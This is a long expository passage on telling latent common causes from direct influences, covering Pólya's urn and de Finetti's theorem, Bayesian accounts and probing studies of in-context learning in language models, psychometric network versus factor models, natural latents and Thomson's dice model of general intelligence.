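The urn and the coin give every sequence the same probability, which is $r!\,b!/(n+1)!$ for a sequence of $n$ draws with $r$ reds and $b$ blacks. After such a sequence, both give the next draw a probability of $(r+1)/(n+2)$ of being red. The coin's tosses don't influence each other; early tosses are informative about later ones only because they are clues to the bias. Someone who sees only the colours can't tell which process produced them, however many times they repeat the whole experiment.

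In the long run, the proportion of red balls in the urn settles to a value that is something like a coin's bias. This value differs from run to run and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The coin has its bias before the first toss, whereas the urn's value comes from the draws, mostly the early ones.

Medical statisticians face this problem when some people fall ill more often than others. Those people may have been more prone to illness from the start, or each illness may have raised their risk of another. Rockhold and Kilpatrick, who modelled counts of illness, note that their methods could not distinguish the second explanation, a Pólya process, from the first.

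### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence of observables is exchangeable if putting its values in a different order never changes their probability. The urn meets this condition, since red-red-black, red-black-red and black-red-red all have probability 1/12. De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of two-valued observables has the same joint distribution as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias:

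$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1p^{\,r}(1-p)^{n-r}f(p)\,dp.$$

Exactly one distribution $f$ of the bias works for a given sequence, and for Pólya's urn it is uniform. Conversely, tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are always exchangeable.

Exchangeability yields a much simpler latent variable than Suppes and Zanotti's. Theirs needed a separate value for every pattern of observables, while de Finetti's is a single number that affects every observable in the same way. The result is still only a statement about probabilities, and it applies even to the urn, where there is no coin.

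The sequence must also be able to continue forever while staying exchangeable. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball, and someone draws both, one after the other. The two orders are equally likely, so the pair is exchangeable, but the colours always differ. A coin with bias $p$ gives the same result twice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is never below 1/2, so no hidden bias can explain this pair.

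Ordinary text is not exchangeable, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are not equally likely. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) therefore applies the theorem to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only if the model assigns the same probability to every ordering of a sequence. A prompt that lists independent examples of a task comes closer to meeting this condition, because the order of the examples should not matter. The condition is also a closer approximation when the goal is to infer a document's topic, which depends less on word order than the document's meaning does. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) uses the theorem to connect next-word prediction with inferring a hidden topic.

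### Changing one draw and changing the bias

As with the network and the common cause, an experimenter can tell the urn from the coin by interfering. In the urn, the experimenter picks out the red ball on purpose and then follows the usual rule of returning it with another. With the coin, the experimenter turns the first toss to show heads, however it landed. The probability that the second draw is red is then:

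| What happens to the first draw | Urn | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has seen it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Someone observes that it is red | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The experimenter forces it to be red | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Forcing the first ball to be red changes the urn's contents just as drawing a red ball by chance would, so the effect on later draws is the same. Turning a coin to heads by hand doesn't change its bias or give any evidence about it, so forcing heads, unlike observing heads, doesn't change the prediction for later flips. *Do Finetti* (2024) studies interventions on exchangeable data more generally and includes a causal version of Pólya's urn.

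The experimenter could instead change the latent variable by swapping the coin for one with a known bias of 0.9. Every toss would then come up heads with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The nearest equivalent in the urn is to start with nine red balls and one black. Each draw, considered on its own, is then red with probability 0.9, but each draw still influences the later ones. The second draw is red with probability 10/11 after a red and 9/11 after a black. Both changes shift all the observables together, but changing the common cause removes their correlation, while changing the urn's starting contents leaves a correlation of 1/11.

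### The same test in a language model

A researcher can easily replace a polite sentence in a language model's input with a rude one and see whether the continuation becomes rude too. If it does, the result fits two explanations. Each word could directly influence the next, as in the urn, or the model could be inferring a hidden property of the writer, since a rude sentence is evidence of a rude writer.

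Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the difficulty with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box is opened contains the prize. Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks one at random, adds this choice to its input and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. The model has treated its own choice as the expert's. To get the right answer, it would have to treat the choice as an intervention, which provides no information about where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues stress that this calculation requires knowing the causal structure, not just the joint distribution of choices and outcomes.

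The same mistake would hide the difference between the urn and the coin. Suppose a model learns from many records of bent coins, and a researcher then writes "heads" as the first toss of a new record. The true probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2. If the model continues the record as if it were genuine, it gives 2/3, the correct probability for the urn, even though it learned from coins and may be tracking a hidden bias.

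As a program, a language model resembles the urn because its earlier output influences its later output. It is an open question whether that influence goes through many separate associations between words or through a single summary, such as "this writer is rude". To find out, an experimenter would have to change the summary while keeping the text the same, for example by steering the model's activations.

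A failure to respond to a forced word would also be ambiguous. Ortega and colleagues show that suitable training can teach a system to treat its own actions as interventions. Such a system could use the hidden property to choose its next word without treating the forced word as evidence about that property.

### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

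On their account, the model infers a latent concept that the examples share, much as someone infers the bias of a coin from its tosses. Each training document has a concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, in which a name comes first, then a nationality, then an occupation. The best possible prediction averages over the concepts, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt:

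$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int P(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\,P(c\mid\text{prompt})\,dc.$$

Each example shifts the weights on the possible concepts. If every example is twice as probable under one concept as under another, ten examples multiply the odds in favour of the first by 1,024. The model only has to select a concept it already learned in training.

The main complication is that such prompts are unlike the training documents. In a biography, "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most likely answer still becomes the right one as the number of examples grows, provided that the evidence within each example outweighs the misleading evidence where examples join. They assume that the model has learned the distribution of its training data exactly and that the data included the required concept.

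They tested the idea on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Small transformers learned to use the examples in a prompt, and larger ones did better. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, accuracy was 60 percent with 4 layers and 85 percent with 16. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept, when its token sequences were random, and when the prompt used a concept absent from the training data.

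These failures are good evidence that a mixture of concepts in the training data matters. But Xie and colleagues put the concepts into the data themselves, and the results don't show whether the trained model represents them with one internal variable or with many separate associations. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) examines which components of a predefined concept a model recovers from its examples, rather than inferring the concept from good predictions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the latent-concept account to large models and treats steering as another way of changing the model's belief about the concept.

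### Does the order of the examples matter?

Xie and colleagues found that rearranging the same four examples in a prompt changed their model's accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. The order would not matter if the model treated the examples like tosses of an unknown coin.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property, which requires every future draw to have the same probability of being red, given the draws so far. In Pólya's urn, once the first ball is red, the second is red with probability 2/3. The third is red with probability 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. If a model continues a sequence with its own samples, its predictions should not change on average, because the samples contain no new information. If its predictions do change on average, the sequence is not exchangeable,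 and no fixed hidden bias can account for it.

Falck and colleagues gave the models data from a known source, let them generate more, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of possible biases and reweights them by the laws of probability. Their tests covered Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, up to GPT-4:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 coin flips, then 25 generated by the model | Most models passed; GPT-4 failed at two of the three biases |
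| 50 coin flips, then 100 generated by the model | More frequent failures |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve, then 50 generated by the model | All models failed clearly except GPT-3.5, which deviated in other settings |
| 80 patients with a symptom and a diagnosis in words, then 40 generated by the model | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models tested, both deviated |

They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also point out that small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63 percent chance of making at least one error in 100 steps, so they emphasise the shorter continuations.

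The tests can't distinguish a hidden bias from direct influence, because Pólya's urn passes them exactly as the coin does. A failure is evidence against both simple models. It isn't direct evidence against Xie and colleagues' latent concept, because in their theory order can matter even when the concept is known. Falck and colleagues refute the narrower claim that models treat the examples as interchangeable clues to one fixed quantity.

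Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, describe a departure from exchangeability. All the models they tested initially favoured heads. Those without instruction tuning mostly gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent even when the prompt stated a different bias, but they adjusted when the prompt contained actual flips. Gupta and colleagues then tested the models on 100 flips in which the probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating didn't fit the models' predictions well. A version that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a number slightly below 1 at every flip fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly.

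Discounting makes the order of heads and tails matter. Suppose heads and tails each start with a weight of 1, and the discount is 0.9. The probability of another head is 0.585 after heads, heads, tails, but 0.631 after tails, heads, heads. Without discounting, both would be 0.6. The discounted rule satisfies the martingale property exactly, so a model can pass Falck and colleagues' test even though order affects its predictions.

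Both kinds of explanation can account for discounting. The hidden bias might drift, so that old flips become less relevant, or the urn might gradually lose its old balls. The order effect rules out a fixed bias, but it doesn't settle whether there is a hidden quantity.

*BayesBench* (2026) measures how far models are from the Bayesian ideal by having them estimate the bias of a coin over 100 flips. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the different biases more clearly. Smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while larger ones frequently became overconfident.

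Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order affects the predictions and measure how much accuracy is lost as a result. They express the loss in bits, where predicting a fair coin gives a loss of one bit per flip. After 256 flips, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits higher than that of the Bayesian predictions, and the 14B model's was 0.011 bits higher. Both figures include a 1 percent weight on a 50-50 guess. With few flips, the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequency of heads.

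Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to positional encoding, the signals that mark each token's place in the text. When they reset these positions within each example, order-related variation in Qwen2.5-7B fell by a factor of about 21. A model could therefore be sensitive to order because of how it processes a prompt, regardless of what it infers about the source of the examples.

They also looked for the counts of each outcome inside the models. A linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from the activations, recovered the counts almost perfectly. Transplanting the relevant part of the activations from one prompt into another moved the second prompt's predictions most of the way to the first's, while transplanting random parts had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models use a running summary of the flips. But these counts are enough to work out either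 the contents of Pólya's urn or the best estimate of the coin's bias, so finding them inside the models doesn't favour one account over the other.

A source with changing hidden states allows a more demanding test. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models long sequences from 40 artificial sources, each using an alphabet of two or three letters. Each source moved between hidden states, and the probability of the next letter depended on the current state. The ideal predictor tracks a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next letter but different probabilities for later letters, so a belief state can contain more information than the next-letter prediction.

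Linear probes recovered the belief states well, with peak $R^2$ values from 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. For two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more information about the belief state than the correct next-letter probabilities did. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the encoded belief with another, the model's predictions shifted to match the new belief, but inserting a random belief didn't produce this shift. These results favour a compact internal summary over a rule that uses only the last letter. Balcells and colleagues caution that the activations might encode some other feature from which the belief state can be recovered, and that their interventions might work only through the next-letter probabilities.

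The hidden states in this experiment belonged to the program that generated the letters. A model that tracks them represents that program, which doesn't mean the model has a trait of its own. Likewise, a model might infer from its prompt that the writer is anxious and use this to continue the text, without being disposed to write anxiously elsewhere.

### Completing another person's questionnaires

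Hsu, Chou and Chen (November 2026) studied this kind of inference in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, using data from 272 Taiwanese students who had completed seven questionnaires on subjects including empathy, personality, loneliness and satisfaction with life. They gave a language model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer the others as if it were that student. The model received each question separately, so any consistency among its answers had to come from the student's answers in the prompt and what the model had learned in training.

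The 14 model variants came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Hsu and colleagues compared the models' correlations between 16 subscales with the students' correlations. Larger models reproduced the pattern better, but they also exaggerated it. A score of 1 means that a model's correlations were the same overall size as the students'. The small models scored below 1, and the largest instruction-tuned model scored 1.53. Measurement error weakens correlations in human data, but after correction for it, the models with at least 7 billion parameters still scored 1.19 to 1.39.

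A model may infer a few traits from the answers it sees and then answer too consistently with them. Learned links between particular questions could have the same effect, especially since the main analysis used the model's most probable answer to each question, which removes much of the random variation of the kind found in human answers. The behavioural results don't distinguish between these explanations.

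Hsu and colleagues then used probes to predict the answers from nine models' activations just before each reply. The correlations among these predicted answers were exaggerated in every model, with scores from 1.38 to 1.77, compared with 0.52 to 1.53 for the models' actual answers. This may not mean that even the smallest models contain a strong trait structure that they fail to express.

Their synthetic control shows why this would be premature. They generated 272 artificial students whose scores followed the human correlations, turned those scores into artificial activations with random weights, and added noise. The true score was therefore 1. The same probing method recovered about 1.05 with little noise, but about 1.5 with a lot of noise. This is probably because the probe, ridge regression, suppresses weak signals more than strong ones, and the strongest signals are those that many subscales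 share, so the predicted answers are more alike than the real ones.

Hsu and colleagues used the control to estimate this inflation for each model and obtained baselines from 1.11 to 1.48. Subtracting these baselines left an excess of −0.09 to 0.66, so the method itself could account for all of the exaggeration for at least one model. Across the nine models, those with a larger excess still tended to exaggerate more in their answers, with a correlation of 0.88. The correction is rough because the noise estimates came from a different analysis. In a separate check, shuffling the activations of Llama 8B Instruct reduced its score from 1.70 to 0.25, which supports the more modest claim that the activations contain information about the individual student.

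They also found a direction for each subscale and compared the similarities between directions with the students' correlations. In Qwen 14B Instruct the two matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. In the base version, without instruction tuning, the correlation was only 0.13, but its answers still exaggerated the human pattern, with a score of 1.28. This exaggeration therefore doesn't seem to require that arrangement of directions. Hsu and colleagues ran exploratory steering experiments and do not claim to have found a causal path from these directions to the answers.

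## What correlations alone can still tell apart

Equivalent models can differ in how believable they are. Van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, argue that a restriction with a clear meaning in one kind of model often has no clear meaning when translated into the other. For example, the missing link in the chain of three symptoms becomes an exact cancellation between two latent variables in the latent-variable version.

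Translating a factor model into a network can be just as awkward. Suppose ten test scores depend on one factor, so that ten loadings determine all their correlations. The equivalent network has 45 links, and the partial correlation for each pair must be the product of two numbers, one per test. A single cause explains why ten numbers are enough, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if 45 separate influences followed this rule. Data that follow it therefore favour the factor model.

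This argument depends on what else we know about the network. In the mutualism simulation by van der Maas and colleagues, every ability helped every other equally. That network also follows the rule, and a single number describes all its links.

### Three predictions about partial correlations

The two explanations make different predictions if we compare simple versions of each, namely a single factor and a sparse network, in which many pairs have no direct link. The test uses partial correlations. Take three observables A, B and C, and write $r_{AB}$ for the ordinary correlation between A and B. With C held fixed, the partial correlation between A and B is

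$$r_{AB\mid C}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{1-r_{AC}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{BC}^2}}.$$

In a one-factor model, the correlation between two observables is the product of their loadings. If three observables each load 0.7, every correlation is 0.49 and every partial correlation is 0.49/1.49, or about 0.33. Holding one observable fixed removes only part of the association between the other two, because that observable measures the factor imperfectly.

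Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, prove that this holds for any number of bell-curved observables that depend on one factor. ("Zero-order" correlations are the ordinary kind, with nothing held fixed.) The proof assumes that no loading is exactly 0, 1 or −1, and that whatever else affects each observable is independent of the rest. The two models then differ on three points:

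| Can a partial correlation... | One factor | Sparse network |
|---|---|---|
| be zero? | No | Yes, where there is no direct link |
| have the opposite sign to the ordinary correlation? | No | Yes |
| be stronger than the ordinary correlation? | No | Yes |

To illustrate the first point, suppose three variables form a chain, A–B–C, with correlations of 0.7 between neighbours. A and C correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and their partial correlation given B is zero. To fit one factor, we need loadings whose pairwise products are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.49. Apart from reversing all the signs, the only solution is a loading of 0.7 for A and C and exactly 1 for B. The factor is then just B, which the researcher has already measured.

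Holding a variable fixed can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose long working hours make people drink more coffee and feel more tired, while coffee makes them less tired. Hours might correlate at 0.7 with both coffee and tiredness, which might correlate at 0.4 with each other. With hours held fixed, the correlation between coffee and tiredness is then −0.18. A single factor can't produce these correlations, because the loading for hours would have to exceed 1.

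A partial correlation can also be stronger than the ordinary one. If A correlates at 0.3 with B and 0.4 with C, while B and C correlate at −0.2, the partial correlation between A and B given C is 0.42. A single factor can't produce these correlations either, because the product of the three would have to be a square, and here it is negative.

But many networks differ from a factor model only on the first point. If every direct link in a network is positive, holding another observable fixed can weaken a correlation but never reverse or strengthen it. This matters for the intelligence dispute because the links in the mutualism model are positive: abilities help each other.

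In the published version of their paper, Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2018) extend the proof to partial correlations that hold any subset of the other observables fixed. They also turn it into a test and demonstrate it on fourteen questions about extraversion. The test resamples the data many times and rejects the one-factor model if some partial correlation is reliably stronger than the ordinary correlation or has the opposite sign. A network whose links are all positive produces no such partial correlations, so the test cannot detect it.

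The test in *Latent Variable Models and Networks* uses three predictions on which the two models differ to compare their likelihoods, meaning how probable each model makes the data. Its result can favour either model, whereas the earlier test can only reject one of them.

It is hard to establish from a finite sample that a partial correlation is zero. If all the loadings on a single factor are 0.7, the partial correlation between two observables with $m$ others held fixed is $0.49/(1+0.49m)$. With 20 observables, this is about 0.05. In a sample of 400 people, the standard error of an estimated partial correlation is also about 0.05. A researcher who deletes every link that isn't clearly different from zero could therefore get a sparse network from data that a single factor produced.

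### Four observables and the tetrad test

Three observables have three correlations, and a one-factor model has three loadings to match them. The model fits perfectly unless the solution requires an impossible loading. A fourth observable adds three correlations but only one loading, so the model can fail in more ways.

Four observables can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, we multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. Under a one-factor model, each product contains all four loadings once, so all three products must be equal. The difference between two such products is called a tetrad, so every tetrad must be zero under this model.

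In a chain A–B–C–D with correlations of 0.7 between neighbours, observables two steps apart correlate at 0.49 and the two ends at 0.343. The products are:

| Pairs | Product of correlations |
|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| A with C, B with D | 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24 |
| A with D, B with C | 0.343 × 0.7 = 0.24 |

No single factor can reproduce these correlations. The last two products are equal, though, so a researcher who compared only those two would miss this.

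Measurement error affects the tetrad test less than it affects the search for missing links. Suppose that random error makes up 20 percent of the variance of each score, which multiplies every correlation by 0.8. In the chain of three, the correlations become 0.56, 0.56 and 0.392, and the partial correlation between the two ends rises from zero to 0.11, because holding a noisy measure of B fixed doesn't hold B itself fixed. The two ends now appear to be directly linked, and a single factor fits the three observables perfectly, with a loading of 0.89 for B.

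In the chain of four, the same error multiplies all three products by 0.64, giving 0.31, 0.15 and 0.15, so the first still differs from the other two. Independent measurement error never makes unequal products equal, because each product contains every observable exactly once, so all three shrink by the same factor.

### What a failed one-factor model leaves open

A failed test doesn't rule out a common cause. Suppose four questions about health all reflect one illness, each with a loading of 0.7, but two of them are also directly linked because they ask about walking different distances. That link might raise their correlation from 0.49 to 0.8. The product of correlations that includes this pair is then 0.39 and the other two products are 0.24, so the one-factor model fails even though the illness affects all four answers.

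Which variables the researcher measures can also change the result. Suppose four abilities each correlate at 0.7 with reading skill and have no other links. If the researcher measures reading, the four abilities are uncorrelated once reading is held fixed, and the data look like a sparse network with reading at its centre. Without reading, the four abilities all correlate with each other at 0.49, and one factor fits the data perfectly. That factor is reading skill, which is real but unmeasured. Whether it causes the four abilities depends on the direction of the influences.

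Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, compare A→B→C, in which A affects B, with A←B→C, in which B causes both of the others. The two differ only in the direction of the effect between A and B, and they fit every correlation table equally well. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing B, because A should respond only in the second case. Van Bork and colleagues conclude that observational data can reject a common cause but can't verify one, since some other causal structure will always fit equally well.

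Some psychologists avoid the causal question by treating a factor as a summary of the variance that the observables share. Van Bork and colleagues point out that such a factor is part of the scores, so it can't also cause them. They prefer to treat the factor as a cause when there is good reason to expect a common cause, because researchers usually want to explain the correlations, not just summarise them.

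The formulas above also assume that each observable depends linearly on the factor. Answers to yes-or-no questions don't, because the probability of a yes can't rise above one. When the questions differ in difficulty, ordinary correlations between the answers can violate the tetrad rule even though one latent variable explains them all, so analyzing these answers requires methods made for binary data.

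### Why dense networks escape

These tests depend on the network being sparse. When a single factor generates the data, no partial correlation is zero, so the corresponding network links every pair of observables. Waldorp and Marsman (2020) make this point in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, in response to a worry that partial correlations remove everything the observables share. If they did, single-factor data would produce a network with no links.

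A dense network can match a one-factor model on all the tests. In the mutualism simulation with 16 abilities, the algebra gives a correlation of 0.51 for every pair, so all the tetrads are zero. Every partial correlation is 0.063, which is positive and weaker than 0.51, as a one-factor model requires. No amount of data on the final scores would reveal that the abilities had strengthened each other.

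The same problem arises for groups of observables within a larger network. *Exploratory graph analysis* describes how several latent variables would appear as several clusters, each with many strong links among its members. Direct influences within each group could produce the same clusters, so finding few links between clusters doesn't show whether latent variables or direct influences produced the dense links within them.

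### Comparing the models on the same data

A fair comparison must test both models against the same correlations. This is easy to get wrong because a network usually shows partial correlations, while a factor model describes ordinary ones. In *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models* (2020), Kan, de Jonge and colleagues reply to an analysis by Dennis McFarland in which the network fitted partial correlations better and the factor models fitted ordinary ones better. They attribute this to standard software that can't represent a network of partial correlations. To make the comparison fair, they calculate the ordinary correlations that each model implies and compare both sets with the observed ones.

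They applied this method to the 15 subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used intelligence test. From the scores of 1,800 Americans, they estimated a network and removed the links that weren't statistically significant, which left 53 of a possible 105. They then tested this pattern and three factor models on the scores of 1,112 Hungarians.

The measurement model has four correlated abilities: verbal comprehension, perceptual organisation, working memory and speed. The hierarchical model adds *g* as the cause of all four. In the bifactor model, a general factor acts directly on every subtest, alongside the narrower abilities. The results for the Hungarian sample were:

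| Model | Adjustable numbers | RMSEA | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 68 | 0.037 | 37,190 |
| Bifactor | 45 | 0.048 | 37,267 |
| Hierarchical *g* | 36 | 0.056 | 37,317 |
| Measurement | 38 | 0.056 | 37,324 |

RMSEA measures misfit, and values up to 0.05 count as good. BIC combines misfit with a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower is better. The network scored better on both measures despite the penalty, and Kan and colleagues take this as support for a network view of intelligence.

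Checking the network against data from a second country matters because a network chosen to fit American data would naturally fit those data well. But both samples took the same test. If two subtests resemble each other for some incidental reason, the resemblance will probably appear in both countries. The network can represent it with one link, whereas these factor models can represent few such details. A factor model with a few direct links chosen from the American data would have been a closer competitor. Kan and colleagues accept that factor models they didn't consider might do better.

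They also warn that a model can fit the scores well without describing what caused them. If a network with mostly positive links produced the scores, a bifactor model could still summarise them well. Likewise, the winning network might summarise the effects of several common causes.

### Natural latents

Many latent variables may satisfy local independence for the same data. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which the joint distribution determines the variable uniquely, up to relabelling. They consider two reasoners who make the same predictions about some observables but explain them with different latent variables, and ask when one reasoner's variable must be a function of the other's, whatever variable the other has chosen.

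Their answer has two conditions. The first, which they call mediation, is local independence. The second, redundancy, requires that any one of the observables is enough to work out the variable. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Their standard example is a gas with the same temperature throughout. Any sizeable portion is enough to work out the temperature, and, given the temperature, the detailed motions in well-separated portions are independent.

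The proof is short for two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Suppose a variable $R$ meets the redundancy condition, so we can calculate it from either observable, and let $M$ be any variable that makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent once its value is fixed. With $M$ fixed, the value of $R$ calculated from $X_1$ is independent of the value calculated from $X_2$. But these two values are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so the value of $M$ determines the value of $R$.

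Every variable that satisfies local independence therefore determines the natural latent. This includes the artificial variable of Suppes and Zanotti, which has a separate value for each pattern of observables and so also carries much other information. If two variables are both natural latents, each determines the other, so they differ only in how their values are labeled, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

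Wentworth and Lorell also prove that redundancy is necessary for this guarantee. Conditioning on $X_1$ trivially makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, because a fixed $X_1$ can't vary with anything. The same is true of $X_2$. Each observable is therefore a possible $M$, so a variable that every possible $M$ determines must be recoverable from each observable alone. Redundancy isn't sufficient without mediation, since a constant can be recovered from any observable.

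Exact natural latents are rare. In an Ising model, every combination of values has some positive probability. Nothing we calculate from one observable will then always equal something we calculate from another, unless it is a constant. Most interesting cases are approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Let $\epsilon_{med}$ be the error in local independence, and let $\epsilon_{red}$ be the most uncertainty about $R$ that remains after seeing one observable. Then the uncertainty about $R$ given $M$ is at most

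$$\epsilon_{med}+2\epsilon_{red}.$$

They illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{med}$ is zero. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the bound, knowing the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits, out of a possible one bit.

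A single answer or coin flip usually reveals far too little to satisfy redundancy, but grouping observables can help. An observable that loads 0.7 on a factor leaves 51 percent of the factor's variance unexplained, while the sum of 50 such observables leaves only 2 percent. Two halves of a 100-question test can therefore come close to satisfying redundancy even though no single question does. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend grouping because their error bounds worsen as the number of observables grows.

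The guarantee allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that both reasoners make exactly the same predictions, and it can fail when their predictions differ slightly. It also covers only variables that the observables nearly determine. Much of what people care about, such as someone's private intentions, may leave too little trace in any one group of observations for the guarantee to apply.

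A natural latent does not have to be a cause. The coin flips in Wentworth and Lorell's example have exactly the same joint distribution as draws from Pólya's urn, so every figure in the example also applies to the urn. Two large batches of draws give nearly the same estimate of the urn's long-run proportion of red balls, and the batches are independent given that proportion. The proportion is therefore a natural latent, even though it is a result of the draws. If a language model's answers have a natural latent, every latent-variable account that satisfies local independence must contain it, even if it is only a by-product of direct links among the answers.

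## One factor in the answers of many models

One of a model's answers can directly affect another only if there is some route between them, such as earlier text in the same conversation. But researchers who give questionnaires to language models often ask each question in a new conversation. In that case, the model would answer question 12 with the same probabilities even if nobody had asked question 11.

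Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects to the view that a capability is nothing more than behaviour and yet belongs in a causal theory. A language model's results on reasoning tasks may correlate with its results on tasks about what other people think and want, but one behaviour doesn't cause the other. The objection applies equally to a network of separate answers. If the answers can't influence each other, the couplings between them can't represent influence, and a common cause may seem to be the only explanation left.

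One reply is that the traits could have influenced each other during training. In the mutualism model, abilities such as vocabulary and memory help each other while they grow, but the finished scores don't affect each other. Similarly, learning one habit might make another easier to learn. Researchers can test this by training one trait and measuring the others.

The objection also does not account for the fact that the same parameters produce all of a model's answers. Two answers can therefore depend on many of the same parts, even if neither affects the other and no single part affects every answer. More than a century ago, Thomson worked out how this kind of overlap would affect test scores.

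### Thomson's dice

By 1916, Spearman's case for *g* rested on a pattern he called a hierarchy. In a perfect hierarchy, any two columns of the correlation table are proportional, which is equivalent to zero tetrads. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) set out to produce this pattern with dice.

Suppose someone throws a handful of dice and records the total, then leaves half of them on the table, rethrows the rest and records the new total. Over many repetitions, the two totals correlate at 0.5. More generally, if one total uses $a$ dice, the other uses $b$, and they have $c$ in common, the correlation is

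$$r=\frac{c}{\sqrt{ab}}.$$

The dice are independent, so only the shared ones contribute to the covariance, and each contributes the variance of one die. The variances of the two totals are $a$ and $b$ times the variance of one die.

Thomson then designed ten imaginary tests using 145 dice. 109 dice counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. For example, two of the tests used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common, so their correlation was $5/\sqrt{420}$, or 0.244. For comparison, Thomson calculated the correlations for ten tests that all shared the same 19 dice, which formed a true general factor. The two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that telling them apart would take more than a thousand subjects.

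Thomson and some students threw 5,220 dice to simulate 36 boys taking the ten tests without a general factor. Spearman's criterion should be about 1 when there is a general factor, and the four pairs of columns that qualified for it averaged 1.04. Thomson considered the existence of general ability "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, which makes the example look contrived. A later version leaves them to chance, and Carnegie Mellon University's *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (2009) gives a short derivation. Suppose there are $N$ independent components of equal strength. Test A uses each one with probability $p$, and test B uses each one with probability $q$. On average, A uses $Np$ components, B uses $Nq$, and they share $Npq$. The dice formula then gives

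$$r=\frac{Npq}{\sqrt{Np\cdot Nq}}=\sqrt{pq}.$$

A single factor with loadings $\sqrt p$ and $\sqrt q$ predicts the same correlation, because in a one-factor model the correlation is the product of the loadings.

If there are 1,000 components and $p=q=0.5$, each test uses about 500 and they share about 250, so the correlation is 250/500 = 0.5. A single factor on which both tests load 0.71 gives the same correlation. If $p=0.8$ and $q=0.2$, the tests use 800 and 200 components and share 160, and the correlation is 0.4.

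The match extends to any number of tests. With four tests, each of the three products of correlations is the square root of the product of all four fractions, so the tetrads are zero. An actual draw of components will differ slightly from these averages. When two tests each draw exactly 500 components from 1,000, the number they share has a standard deviation of about 8, which gives the correlation a standard deviation of about 0.016.

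*g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) describes a simulation with 1,000 people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. Each test used between 154 and 479 abilities from a shared pool of 500, plus others unique to that test. Only three abilities were used in every test, yet one factor accounted for 47.8 percent of the variance in the scores, and a standard statistical test did not reject a one-factor model. The average over a thousand repetitions was lower, at 29 percent.

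### Is the sum of the parts a common cause?

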